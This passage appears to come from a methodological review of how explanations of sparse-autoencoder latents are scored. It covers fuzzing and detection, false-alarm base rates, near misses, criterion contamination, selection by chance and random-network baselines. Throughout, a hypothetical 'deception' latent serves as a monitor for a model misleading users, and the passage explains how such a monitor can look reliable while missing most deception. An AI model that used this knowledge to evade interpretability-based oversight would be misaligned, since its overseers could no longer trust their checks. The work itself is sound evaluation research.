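Detection is simpler. The judge reads a whole passage and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it. SAEBench's automated interpretability measure is of this kind. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right place. In the version used by *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), half the items are correctly marked, a quarter are activating passages with the wrong tokens marked, and a quarter are inactive passages with random marks. Detection and fuzzing are often scored by balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for guessing:

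$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of true cases accepted} + \text{share of false cases rejected})$$

| Score | What the judge predicts | A wrong explanation fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activity at each token | It points to the wrong tokens in the activating fragments, or to tokens in the random ones |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the latent | It doesn't fit the activating passages in the test, or does fit the inactive ones |
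| Fuzzing | Whether the marks are on the active tokens | It fits wrongly marked tokens, or doesn't fit correctly marked ones |

Suppose a latent fires on the word "said", but only in reports of lies. The explanation "the word 'said'" would do well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token in every activating passage. It would do worse on detection if the inactive passages also contained "said". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason. Simulation costs at least five times as much as either, which limits how many passages an evaluator can score.

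A judge could pass some fuzzing tests without reading an explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks in tests stored on Neuronpedia and found that inactive passages had more marks than active ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. On 500 held-out latents, a rule that only compared the number of marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.902, while the language models that had read the explanations reached 0.844. The models may not have used the difference in marks, since one judge's score hardly changed when Chen gave both kinds of passage matching marks. Still, without a control, the level of such a score is weak evidence about the explanation. The simplest control is to shuffle the explanations among latents. In a simulation test on 49 latents, this lowered the average score of Chen's judge from 0.331 to 0.013, so that judge did depend on the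 explanation.

### Other texts, other explanations

New passages usually come from the same collection of texts as the ones the explainer read, so a pattern peculiar to that collection will appear in both, and the explanation will pass. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading this can be. In text from Quora, the sentences that most activated one neuron were questions about the meaning of songs. In text from Wikipedia, they began with dates. In novels, they described people taking documents, cards or a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets.

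The team had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, and in only 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated randomly chosen directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, a phrase Makelov and colleagues later used for the dormant pathways described above. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together and that each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another. Sparse latents may be less prone to this than BERT's neurons, but a researcher should still test a latent's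 explanation on a different kind of text.

Even drawing new activating examples from the same collection can change a latent's score. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 latents in each of two models and measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents, where 1 means perfect reliability. When they redrew the activating examples at random, the values were 0.18 and 0.07 for detection and slightly below zero for simulation. Rewording the explanation had little effect on detection (0.82 and 0.93) but a large effect on fuzzing (0.24 and 0.27).

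However, the averages barely moved. For one model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. This fits Chanin's finding that repeated runs give nearly the same score for a whole autoencoder. Scores for single latents are less reliable, so a reader who wants to know about one "deception" latent should ask for its score on several samples.

### Rare latents and false alarms

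Most tests use about as many activating passages as inactive ones. Paulo and colleagues use 100 of each, although they estimate that a latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. A balanced test takes little compute, but it makes false alarms look much less important than they are.

Suppose an explanation fits 90% of the passages that activate a latent (its hit rate) and 10% of those that don't (its false-alarm rate). It scores 90% on a balanced test. Now suppose the latent is active in one text in a thousand. A million texts would divide like this:

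| | Latent active | Latent inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation fits | 900 | 99,900 | 100,800 |
| Explanation doesn't fit | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the explanation predicts activity, it is right less than 1% of the time:

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{fits}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

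When the latent is active, an auditor can infer that the text probably fits the explanation, since it does 90% of the time, but the auditor learns almost nothing when the latent is inactive, because it is inactive on more than 99% of the texts that fit. A "deception" latent with these figures would miss nearly all deception, despite its score of 90%. The latents that stayed inactive during the party game may have had labels that fit the texts that activated them but also fit many texts that didn't.

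A perfect result on 100 inactive passages wouldn't rule out the problem, because the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. The latent would then be active on only about 3% of the texts that fit the explanation. For half the positive predictions to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of inactive passages.

Another test takes fewer resources and works in the other direction, from the explanation to the latent's activity. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model write five texts that fit an explanation and five that don't, then measures the latent's activity on them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) applies a similar test. In its results, some auto-interpretation scores were too high and others too low. Eight latents scored above 0.9 but fired on none of the new texts, though for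 three of them the fault may lie in how the generated texts began. Other latents scored 0.6 or less but fired on at least 80% of the new texts, and most of these seemed interpretable on inspection.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had already found such errors in OpenAI's explanations for GPT-2 XL. They tested 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. The neurons fired on 64% of the new sentences that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the text that made the neurons fire. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

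They show how a high simulation score can hide such errors with the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers never activates the neuron. But if one text in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random texts has a 0.5% chance of including it, so the explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score. The 64% and 50% figures are for neurons, which often respond to several concepts, and may not hold for latents, but the sampling problem is the same for both.

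### Near misses

The text containing "2001" is a near miss, meaning that it resembles text that activates the neuron but doesn't activate it. Random inactive passages rarely include near misses, so an explanation that gets the topic roughly right is enough to reject almost all of these passages. Near misses supply the missing discriminant test, which is whether the explanation is precise enough to separate text that activates the neuron from similar text that doesn't.

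Take a hypothetical latent that fires only when somebody accuses another person of lying, with the explanation "deception". A judge might do as follows:

| Inactive passages in the test | Activating passages accepted | Inactive passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, match reports and computer code | 95% | 98% | 96.5% |
| Stories about lies in which nobody accuses anyone | 95% | 15% | 55% |

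On the first set of passages, the explanation "deception" scores very well, and the correct explanation, "accusations of lying", could score hardly any higher. Only testing on the second set can distinguish the two explanations.

Finding near misses for thousands of latents is difficult. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each latent on up to 50 random passages where it is inactive, and up to 50 harder ones where it is inactive but a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. (Two language models take turns as explainer and judge, so neither grades its own explanations.) Searching by decoder direction only finds neighbours that the autoencoder has learned. For a "deception" latent, a researcher would still want to add examples of sarcasm, fiction and honest error by hand.

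Scoring against random negatives also can't show whether an explanation is specific to one latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. 101 of the latents were labelled "plural nouns". If two latents with the same label fire on the same texts, the label gets the same detection score for both, even if they play different roles in the model. McCann proposes showing the judge pairs of texts, one that activates only the latent in question and one that activates only a close neighbour. An explanation that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5.

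McCann did not run this test. The labels also averaged only about three words and came from two models and many layers, so one would expect some repetition. "Plural nouns" may be true of all 101 latents, but that doesn't show that any one of them is the model's representation of plural nouns.

### The coffee latent that fired on coffins

Near misses drawn from passages where a latent is inactive can show that its explanation is too broad, but not that the latent also fires on something the explanation leaves out, because the latent is active on those passages. To find them, someone has to choose texts for their content and then check whether the latent fires. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B.

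One latent, automatically labelled "references to coffee", fired on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". It seems to respond to the letters "coff". A latent labelled as detecting "Morocco" fired on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as detecting exposure to hazards fired on a photographer's "exposure". Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone.

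The steering results were mixed. When the team amplified latents, some changed the text as their labels predicted and others did so only at certain strengths or not at all:

| Label | Prompt asks about | Effect of amplifying the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | A favourite drink | Changes from a margarita to coffee |
| Regret, mourning and sadness | Summer | Turns from cheerful to sorrowful |
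| Lists and list-making | Photosynthesis | Becomes a labelled list |
| Tennis | A favourite sport | Changes from baseball to soccer at strength 1 and to tennis at strength 2 |
| Effects of coffee on health | A favourite drink | Becomes coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | An example of a bird | Changes from a hummingbird to an American robin at every strength |

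The last three are weak evidence against their labels. The tennis latent produced tennis, and a robin is arguably an "airborne topic". The "coff" latent is more informative. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The steering result therefore matched the latent's activity, and both contradicted the label. A researcher who tried only prompts about drinks might well have seen coffee disappear and concluded that the label was correct.

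Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so they can't estimate how common such labels are. Automatic labels do carry some information. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sorted latents into three categories by their activity, and classifiers given only the Neuronpedia explanations recovered the categories better than chance. This is a weak test, though, and the "coff" label would probably pass it, since the latent does fire on coffee.

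### Predicting activity and predicting effects

None of the three scores involves changing the model, so none of them tests whether the model uses a latent. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 with a detection score of only 0.6. Its activity is hard to describe, but activating it makes the model write words about reputation. They also devised an intervention score, which measures how much more probable a judge finds an explanation after reading text the model wrote with the latent amplified. In one layer, this score correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing, meaning that latents whose activity was harder to predict tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe.

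Huang and colleagues tested more directly whether explanations are useful. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of some neurons with their values from the same prompt about 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should now answer 2001. Choosing neurons by the scores of their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for explanations about numbers. Choosing neurons whose activity best tracked the concept worked much better. Part of the failure may be due to the neurons rather than the explanations, because the team found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

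### Scoring latents without explanations

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test latents without using an explanation. They show a judge five passages, four that activate a latent and one that doesn't, and ask which is the intruder. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20% of the time. All four activating passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

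The researchers themselves found the intruder 65% of the time on 56 latents from a small model, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. About a third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Its intruder scores also had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so the methods agree partly but are not interchangeable.

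This method separates the coherence of a latent from the skill of the explainer. If a latent scores well on the intruder test but badly on detection, its passages have something in common that the explanation missed, and a better explanation may help. If it scores badly on both, a better explainer probably won't help. Paulo and Belrose also mixed passages from different parts of a latent's activation range. In 51% of trials, a language model picked out the one weakly activating passage placed among four of the strongest, which suggests that many latents respond to something different when they are weakly active.

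Intruder detection shares some weaknesses with the other scores. The intruder activates other latents but need not closely resemble the other four passages, so a vague similarity among those four may be enough for a judge to pick it out. The marked tokens are random in the intruder but active in the other passages, so a judge might notice the odd marks without understanding the passages. Coherence also doesn't prove that the model has a concept, since people found patterns in random directions of BERT, and automatic scores can be much the same for randomly initialised models as for trained ones.

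The method also ignores the latent's label, so the score can't show whether the label is correct. The "coff" latent would probably score well, because four passages with "coff" marked would make the fifth easy to spot. Its score would be the same whether Neuronpedia labeled it "coffee", labeled it "coffins" or left it unlabeled.

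## Finding criterion contamination

A score supports a label only if the label could have failed the test, and some tests are set up in a way that partly guarantees the score. A researcher may pick a latent because it steers well and then report how well it steers, or ask a judge to look for deceit and then count how often the judge finds it. Psychologists faced the same problem when employers checked hiring tests against supervisors' ratings, and most of their definitions and remedies apply to features with little change.

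### Relevance, deficiency and contamination

*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, gives the classic case. A supervisor learns that a worker got a top score on a critical-reasoning test, then rates how well that worker makes decisions. The rating may depend on the test score as much as on the worker's ability. If it does, the test will predict the rating even if it cannot predict good decisions.

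Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, observed that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but had made little effort to think systematically about criteria. Later treatments, including the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), use a distinction that the psychologist Robert Thorndike drew in 1949. The ultimate criterion is the complete goal, for instance everything that makes someone a good administrative assistant. Nobody can measure all of that, so researchers settle for an actual criterion, such as a supervisor's rating form. Texas Wesleyan University's *Evaluating Criterion*, a textbook chapter, defines three terms by comparing the two:

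- *Relevance* is the overlap between them. A rating form that covers typing speed and punctuality is relevant to that extent.
- *Deficiency* is whatever the actual criterion leaves out, such as filing or written communication.
- *Contamination* is whatever it wrongly includes, such as how attractive or likeable the supervisor finds the assistant.

For a latent labelled "deception", the ultimate criterion might be whether the model is misleading the user, and the actual criterion might be a language model's rating of how deceitful an answer is. The rating is deficient if it misses plausible lies, the lies an auditor most needs to catch, and contaminated if it rises whenever a villain speaks in a story.

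SIOP also lists unequal units on a scale and bad weighting in a combined score, two more faults from Brogden and Taylor's classification. AxBench's combined steering score has the weighting fault when it is used to judge a label, as the swindler story showed.

Contamination does not always make a test look better. Let *X* be the test score, *T* true performance, *C* the contaminant and *E* random error, and suppose the supervisor's rating *Y* is their sum:

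$$Y = T + C + E$$

$$\mathrm{cov}(X, Y) = \mathrm{cov}(X, T) + \mathrm{cov}(X, C)$$

Random error is unrelated to *X*, so it drops out of the second line. If *C* is also unrelated to *X*, it only adds noise to the ratings and makes the test look worse than it is, but a *C* that rises with *X* inflates the test's apparent validity. The National Research Council therefore regards contamination as most serious when the irrelevant factor correlates with the predictor.

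In the supervisor's case, the contaminant is the predictor itself. Suppose the test has no relation to true performance, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the supervisor adds half the test score to an otherwise perfect rating. The correlation between test and rating is then

$$r = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.45$$

The National Research Council describes a correlation of 0.40 as not unusual for a real hiring test, so this worthless test would look slightly better than normal. Asking the supervisor for a second rating would not expose the problem, because the same bias would affect both ratings.

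The US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978 (and reproduced in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations), require safeguards to keep test scores from influencing the judgements used as criteria. They also warn against "capitalization on chance", which happens when researchers try many tests and rely on the few that did best. This is a fault in how results are chosen rather than in the criterion, but it also makes a test look better than it is.

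### How a feature's score gets into its own test

Interpretability researchers can make both mistakes. The table lists five common ways this happens, each with a warning sign and a way to fix the test.

| Route | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The same texts produce the label and test it | The score falls on texts from another source | Set test texts aside before anyone writes the label, and take some from another source |
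| One language model writes the explanation and judges the output | The score falls when a person or a different model judges | Change the judge, and hide which texts come from steering |
| Researchers choose features for their steering effect, then grade them on steering | The reported average covers only features that passed | Choose on some prompts, grade on others, and report the features that failed |
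| Researchers tune a strength or threshold on the grading measure | The best setting changes from one group of prompts to the next | Do all the tuning on prompts that play no part in the grade |
| The judge and the feature both respond to surface words | The score falls when the words are gone | Use paraphrases without the key words, and unrelated texts that contain them |

A new judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the old one. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored speed-date transcripts for romantic attraction. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the couple had exchanged contact details. Both read negative words as rejection, although in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction. Agreement between two judges of deceit might likewise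 come from a shared stereotype of how liars talk. Where possible, a researcher should check some ratings against facts that neither judge sees, such as whether the model's statement was true and whether the model gave the right answer in another context.

The judge's instructions can also change the scores. In another case Pita reports, a model found the moral theme of authority 96% more often than people did. With worked examples added to the prompt, it found the theme 38% less often than people did in the same texts. A researcher who tries several rubrics and keeps the one that gives the best steering scores has tuned on the grading measure, even if the latents and steering strengths never changed.

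A judge who rates how deceitful a text is has to know that the topic is deceit, so the researcher can't hide the label completely. But the researcher can mix in unsteered texts and texts steered with other latents, without telling the judge which is which. The researcher can also show the judge the text with ten possible labels and ask which one fits best. A judge who guesses at random will be right 10% of the time, and if the list includes "hostility" and "fiction", the test also shows whether "deception" fits better than those related labels.

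Arad and colleagues chose and graded features by nearly the same measure. They filtered latents by an output score, which measures how much amplifying a latent promotes a word from the latent's list of 20 favoured tokens after one neutral prompt. To test the filter, they generated 50 texts per latent and counted words from the same list. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average count from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference.

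The random control shows that the filter has an effect, but the shared list makes some improvement almost inevitable. The experiment shows that an effect on one prompt usually carries over to others. It can't show that the latent's label is right, because neither measure uses the label. Arad and colleagues' test on AxBench is better evidence for the label, since a separate judge rated those texts for the labelled concept.

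Shared surface words are harder to deal with than the other problems because more data of the same kind will not reveal them. Suppose a latent responds to words such as "secret" and "trick". It will fire on most passages about deceit, amplifying it will make the model write those words, and a careless judge will rate the result as deceitful. The probing and steering scores then agree, even though neither depends on lying. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, calls the general fault "proxy substitution" and distinguishes it from the better-known leakage of test data into training data, since a benchmark without any leakage can still reward the wrong thing.

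An older experiment on BERT and similar models, which Pita also discusses, shows how large the effect can be. The models had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but they mostly relied on how many words the two shared. On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, they were right less than 10% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the deception latent, equivalent test texts might be "I told her the cheque was in the post, and it was still in my drawer" and "The trick to a good omelette is a secret my mother taught me". A latent for deceit should activate on the first but not the second.

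### How good the best of 16,384 useless latents looks

Capitalization on chance is the easiest of these faults to calculate. Suppose a researcher has 200 texts, half of them deceptive, and an autoencoder with 16,384 independent latents, none of which carries any information about deceit. Each latent's prediction for each text is then in effect a coin toss. The researcher computes the accuracy of every latent and keeps the best.

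One such latent gets 100 of the 200 texts right on average. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The accuracies nearly follow a bell curve, and the largest of 16,384 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 3.97 standard deviations above the mean. The expected accuracy of the best latent is therefore

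$$0.5 + 3.97 \times 0.0354 \approx 0.64$$

The exact binomial probabilities give the same answer. A single useless latent gets 128 or more texts right with a probability of about 0.0000456, so the probability that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0000456)^{16384} \approx 0.53$$

About 47 of the latents would reach 60% or more. The probability that any given latent would do so is about 0.003, so a researcher who reported only one of the 47 could present it as highly significant.

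The remedy is to test the chosen latent on texts that had no part in the choice. Its luck does not carry over, so its expected accuracy on new texts is 50%. On 200 new texts it would usually score between 43% and 57%, and it would reach 64% again only about once in 22,000 attempts. More texts in the original search also help:

| Texts used in the search | Expected accuracy of the best latent | Expected accuracy of that latent on new texts |
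|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 50% |
| 200 | 64% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 54% | 50% |

The researcher can use the new texts for only one unbiased test. If the researcher tests 50 useless finalists on the 200 new texts and reports the best result, the expected reported accuracy rises back to about 58%.

A fresh test set also cannot recover a good latent that the search missed. Suppose one of the 16,384 latents has a true accuracy of 60% and the rest are useless. In a search with 200 texts, it would beat all the others only about one time in eight. If a useless latent won instead, the fresh test would correctly show that the winner was useless, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the autoencoder had no latent for deceit.

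Real latents differ from coins in ways that can lower or raise the best score expected by chance. Many are correlated, so there are fewer independent chances than latents. Many also fire rarely, and a latent that is active on only 10 of the 200 texts cannot score above 55%, even if all 10 are deceptive. But researchers often choose a cut-off for each latent on the same texts, which gives each one more chances to score well by luck. The 64% is a rough guide to how sceptical a reader should be, and a researcher can get a better figure for a particular autoencoder by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search.

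When there are too few texts to set many aside, researchers usually use cross-validation instead. They divide the texts into, say, five parts, search for the best latent on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. They must restart the search in each round, because if they choose the latent using all the texts and cross-validate only its cut-off, the score can still be inflated by luck in choosing the latent. Different rounds may also pick different latents. The average score then measures how well the search procedure works, and researchers still need new texts to test a particular latent.

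### Jørgensen and Hansen's rebuttal to AxBench

Most published studies avoid only some of these routes. Jørgensen and Hansen's study is a good example to work through because they argue that AxBench's low steering score for latents was unfair, and they describe their own choices in enough detail to check.

Their main change is to how latents get labels. Instead of asking a language model to describe a latent, they used 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured on what share of the tokens a latent was active. The latent predicts a tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and they tried 19 thresholds for every pair of latent and tag. They scored each pair with a version of F1:

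$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

*TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, and π is the share of posts with the tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set π<sub>0</sub> to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10, so a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They suggest that this weighting works because it favours latents that stay active through much of a post over those that activate only on a passing mention.

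They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs that remained. They steered Gemma 2 9B with each latent on 20 random instructions, at 20 strengths, and had a language model rate the answers as in AxBench. With labels from several forums, steering with the latents scored about as well as AxBench reports for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone.

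The labelling picks the best match for each label from about 131,000 latents per autoencoder, so some matches could be luck. But that luck can't have raised the steering scores, because those come from different texts and a different kind of measurement. A label that matched a latent by accident should do badly when the latent is used for steering. The labels also came from forum users, not from the judge. In both respects, the study is less prone to contamination than a typical test of automatic labels.

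Choosing the steering strength could have inflated the scores more. Suppose a latent steers equally well at all 20 strengths, and the ratings of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.7. An average over 20 answers then has a standard error of about 0.16, and if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 averages will be about 0.29 too high. Jørgensen and Hansen avoided this with cross-validation. They chose each latent's strength on 15 of the instructions, scored it on the other 5, and averaged over ten repetitions of four such splits. They present the individual strengths as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents. But Wu and colleagues say they chose a strength for each concept, so using individual strengths may explain less of the improvement than it seems to.

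Jørgensen and Hansen chose the remaining settings, π<sub>0</sub> and the minimum number of posts, by hand. They ran the procedure, adjusted the settings to raise the concept rating, and repeated this a few times. They also use the concept rating to measure whether the labels are right, and they found the results particularly sensitive to these two settings. The scores from this tuning, on layer 32 and seven of the forums, are therefore contaminated to some degree, and cross-validating the strength does not correct this.

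They reduced this problem by leaving layer 17 and four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics) out of all the tuning. Results were mostly similar across forums, and the improvement over AxBench was general, so the settings do not seem to fit only the data used to choose them. But the held-out layer is part of the same model, and its test used the same family of autoencoders and the same judge. In a harder test, on Llama 3.1 8B with another team's autoencoders, they did not manage to steer the model well. The autoencoders may be the cause, but for now the result holds for only one model.

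The output-score filter looks like the most obvious source of contamination, because it selects latents for their effect on the output, which the test then measures. In an ablation, Jørgensen and Hansen removed the filter and reran the test, and the scores fell only modestly. This is good evidence that the filter did not create the result, although the other settings were still tuned with the filter in place.

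Some of the improvement comes from selecting latents that steer well rather than from labelling them better. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the latents their procedure had selected, those latents still steered better than random latents with Neuronpedia labels. The procedure keeps at most 50 pairs per forum and layer out of some 131,000 latents, mostly for popular topics, while AxBench sampled much more broadly. Both results can be true, because a small group of latents can steer well while the average latent does not.

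The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than the one with prompting, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their own labels. Prompting's scores also rose on those labels, perhaps because "baseball" is an easier instruction than a typical automatic label, and LoRA's might have risen too.

Contamination probably accounts for little of the improvement. The untouched layer and the ablation rule out the worst possibilities, though the scores for layer 32 are still somewhat optimistic. The choice of latents and the easier labels are stronger reasons not to read the study as a reversal of AxBench.

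### Whether steering can supply the true label

Jørgensen and Hansen go further and suggest that successful steering confirms what one may consider the "ground truth" label of a latent. They reason from Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that a neuron can seem to mean different things in different collections of text. If a label derived from Stack Exchange also predicts the effect of steering on unrelated instructions, it is unlikely to be a quirk of Stack Exchange.

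That argument is sound, but a ground truth has to be more trustworthy than the labels it checks, and the judge's ratings are not. With the latent for the tag "training" amplified, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave the concept a 0. With the "spain" latent, the model commented its computer code in Spanish and also got a 0. With the "poster" latent, a concert review nonsensically praised the orchestra's "vibrant posters" and got a 1. In these cases the judge seems to have scored the presence of the word rather than the idea. However, it also gave a 1 for "formula-1" to song lyrics about pole position that never named the sport. Jørgensen and Hansen also had a small group of Danish students rate some texts. The students were somewhat more generous than a language model, but the trial was too small to settle whether the judge favours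 one steering method over another.

Even with a perfect judge, the rating would have a second problem, deficiency, because it measures only how well a text fits the proposed label, not how well it fits others. With the "alcohol" latent amplified, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave "alcohol" the top rating, but "health warnings about drinking" describes the addition better. Steering can expose a bad label, as when the "equipment" latent made the model recommend comfortable shoes and scored 0. A high rating is weaker evidence, because the text may fit other labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen could test this with their existing texts by asking the judge to rate each text against all 50 labels from its forum and checking whether the assigned label gets the highest rating.

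Steering also shows only what a latent does to the output, which often differs from what activates it. If steering determined a latent's correct label, the "primary" latent from Arad and colleagues would be labelled "school". Jørgensen and Hansen's latents seem to be an exception, since most steered as labelled even when selected by activity alone. This may be because a latent that stays active throughout a post about baseball tracks the topic of the whole text, and the model needs the topic both to process text and to generate it.

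Topics are also the easiest case for this method. A text full of baseball words is about baseball, so it hardly matters whether the latent and the judge respond to the words or to the subject. The difference is crucial for "deception", and Stack Exchange has no tag for posts whose authors were lying.

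## Comparing scores with random baselines, supervised features and retrained dictionaries

Even a score free of contamination is hard to interpret on its own. If latents from a network with random weights score just as well, a high score can't show that a latent reflects something the network learned. Let *L* mean that the latent reflects something learned and *S* that it scores above 0.8. Then

$$\frac{P(L \mid S)}{P(\text{not } L \mid S)} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(S \mid L)}{P(S \mid \text{not } L)}$$

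Suppose 90% of latents that reflect something learned score above 0.8, but 85% of the others do too. A researcher who initially gave a latent a 50% chance of reflecting something learned should raise that to only about 51% after seeing a high score. If only 10% of the others scored that high, the probability would rise to 90%. In the first case, a high score is very weak evidence that the latent reflects something learned, but it isn't evidence against it.

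*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this reasoning into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics seemed to find activity in a dead fish.) A researcher applies the same interpretability method to *B* networks with random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the real one:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as well}\}}{1 + B}$$

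Adding 1 to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate within the chosen threshold. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The comparison is fair only if the random networks lack the property named in the label, and whether they do depends on the property.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the models, which differ in their weights and their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer).

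| Version | Weights | Embeddings | Fuzzing score, largest model | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Well above chance | Grows in later layers |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Learned | Similar to trained | Mostly low |
| Randomised throughout | Random, as above | Random but fixed for each token | Similar to trained | Mostly low |
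| Before training | Initial values | Initial values | Similar to trained | Mostly low |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers at every occurrence | Near chance | High |

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was used to generate explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder and then to score those explanations. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that such scores differed clearly between trained and random single-layer networks.

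Latents from the randomised and trained networks look less alike than their scores do. In one randomised network, a latent fired on the letters "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. Another fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", although its explanation described nouns for people or things with authority over something. In the trained network, one latent fired on phrases about economic development.

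To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens. If π(*v*) is the share of the activity that falls on token *v* in the latent's top passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. The random versions mostly had low entropy. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, so a high value isn't a sign of quality. Heap and colleagues looked at entropy and fuzzing scores together and found that only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that predicted their activity. They regard the entropy measure as preliminary.

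Random networks do this well partly because they preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the activations *x* are a sparse combination *z* of directions in a matrix *D*. A layer with random weights *W* then gives

$$x' = Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of *z* are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that these steps did not destroy the sparse structure and could make inputs look sparser than they were. They did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

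Comparison with a random network can refute only some claims about a latent. In one network, before training, a latent fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant people or shoes. The label "the word 'trainers'" is true of that latent and deserves its high score. A random network is therefore a poor null for the claim that a latent correlates with a word, but a good one for the claim that the latent belongs to a computation the model learned, because a random network has learned none. If a "deception" latent were supposed to track the model's own lies, a matching score from a random network would mean that the score was not evidence for the label, but the latent in the trained network might still track lies.

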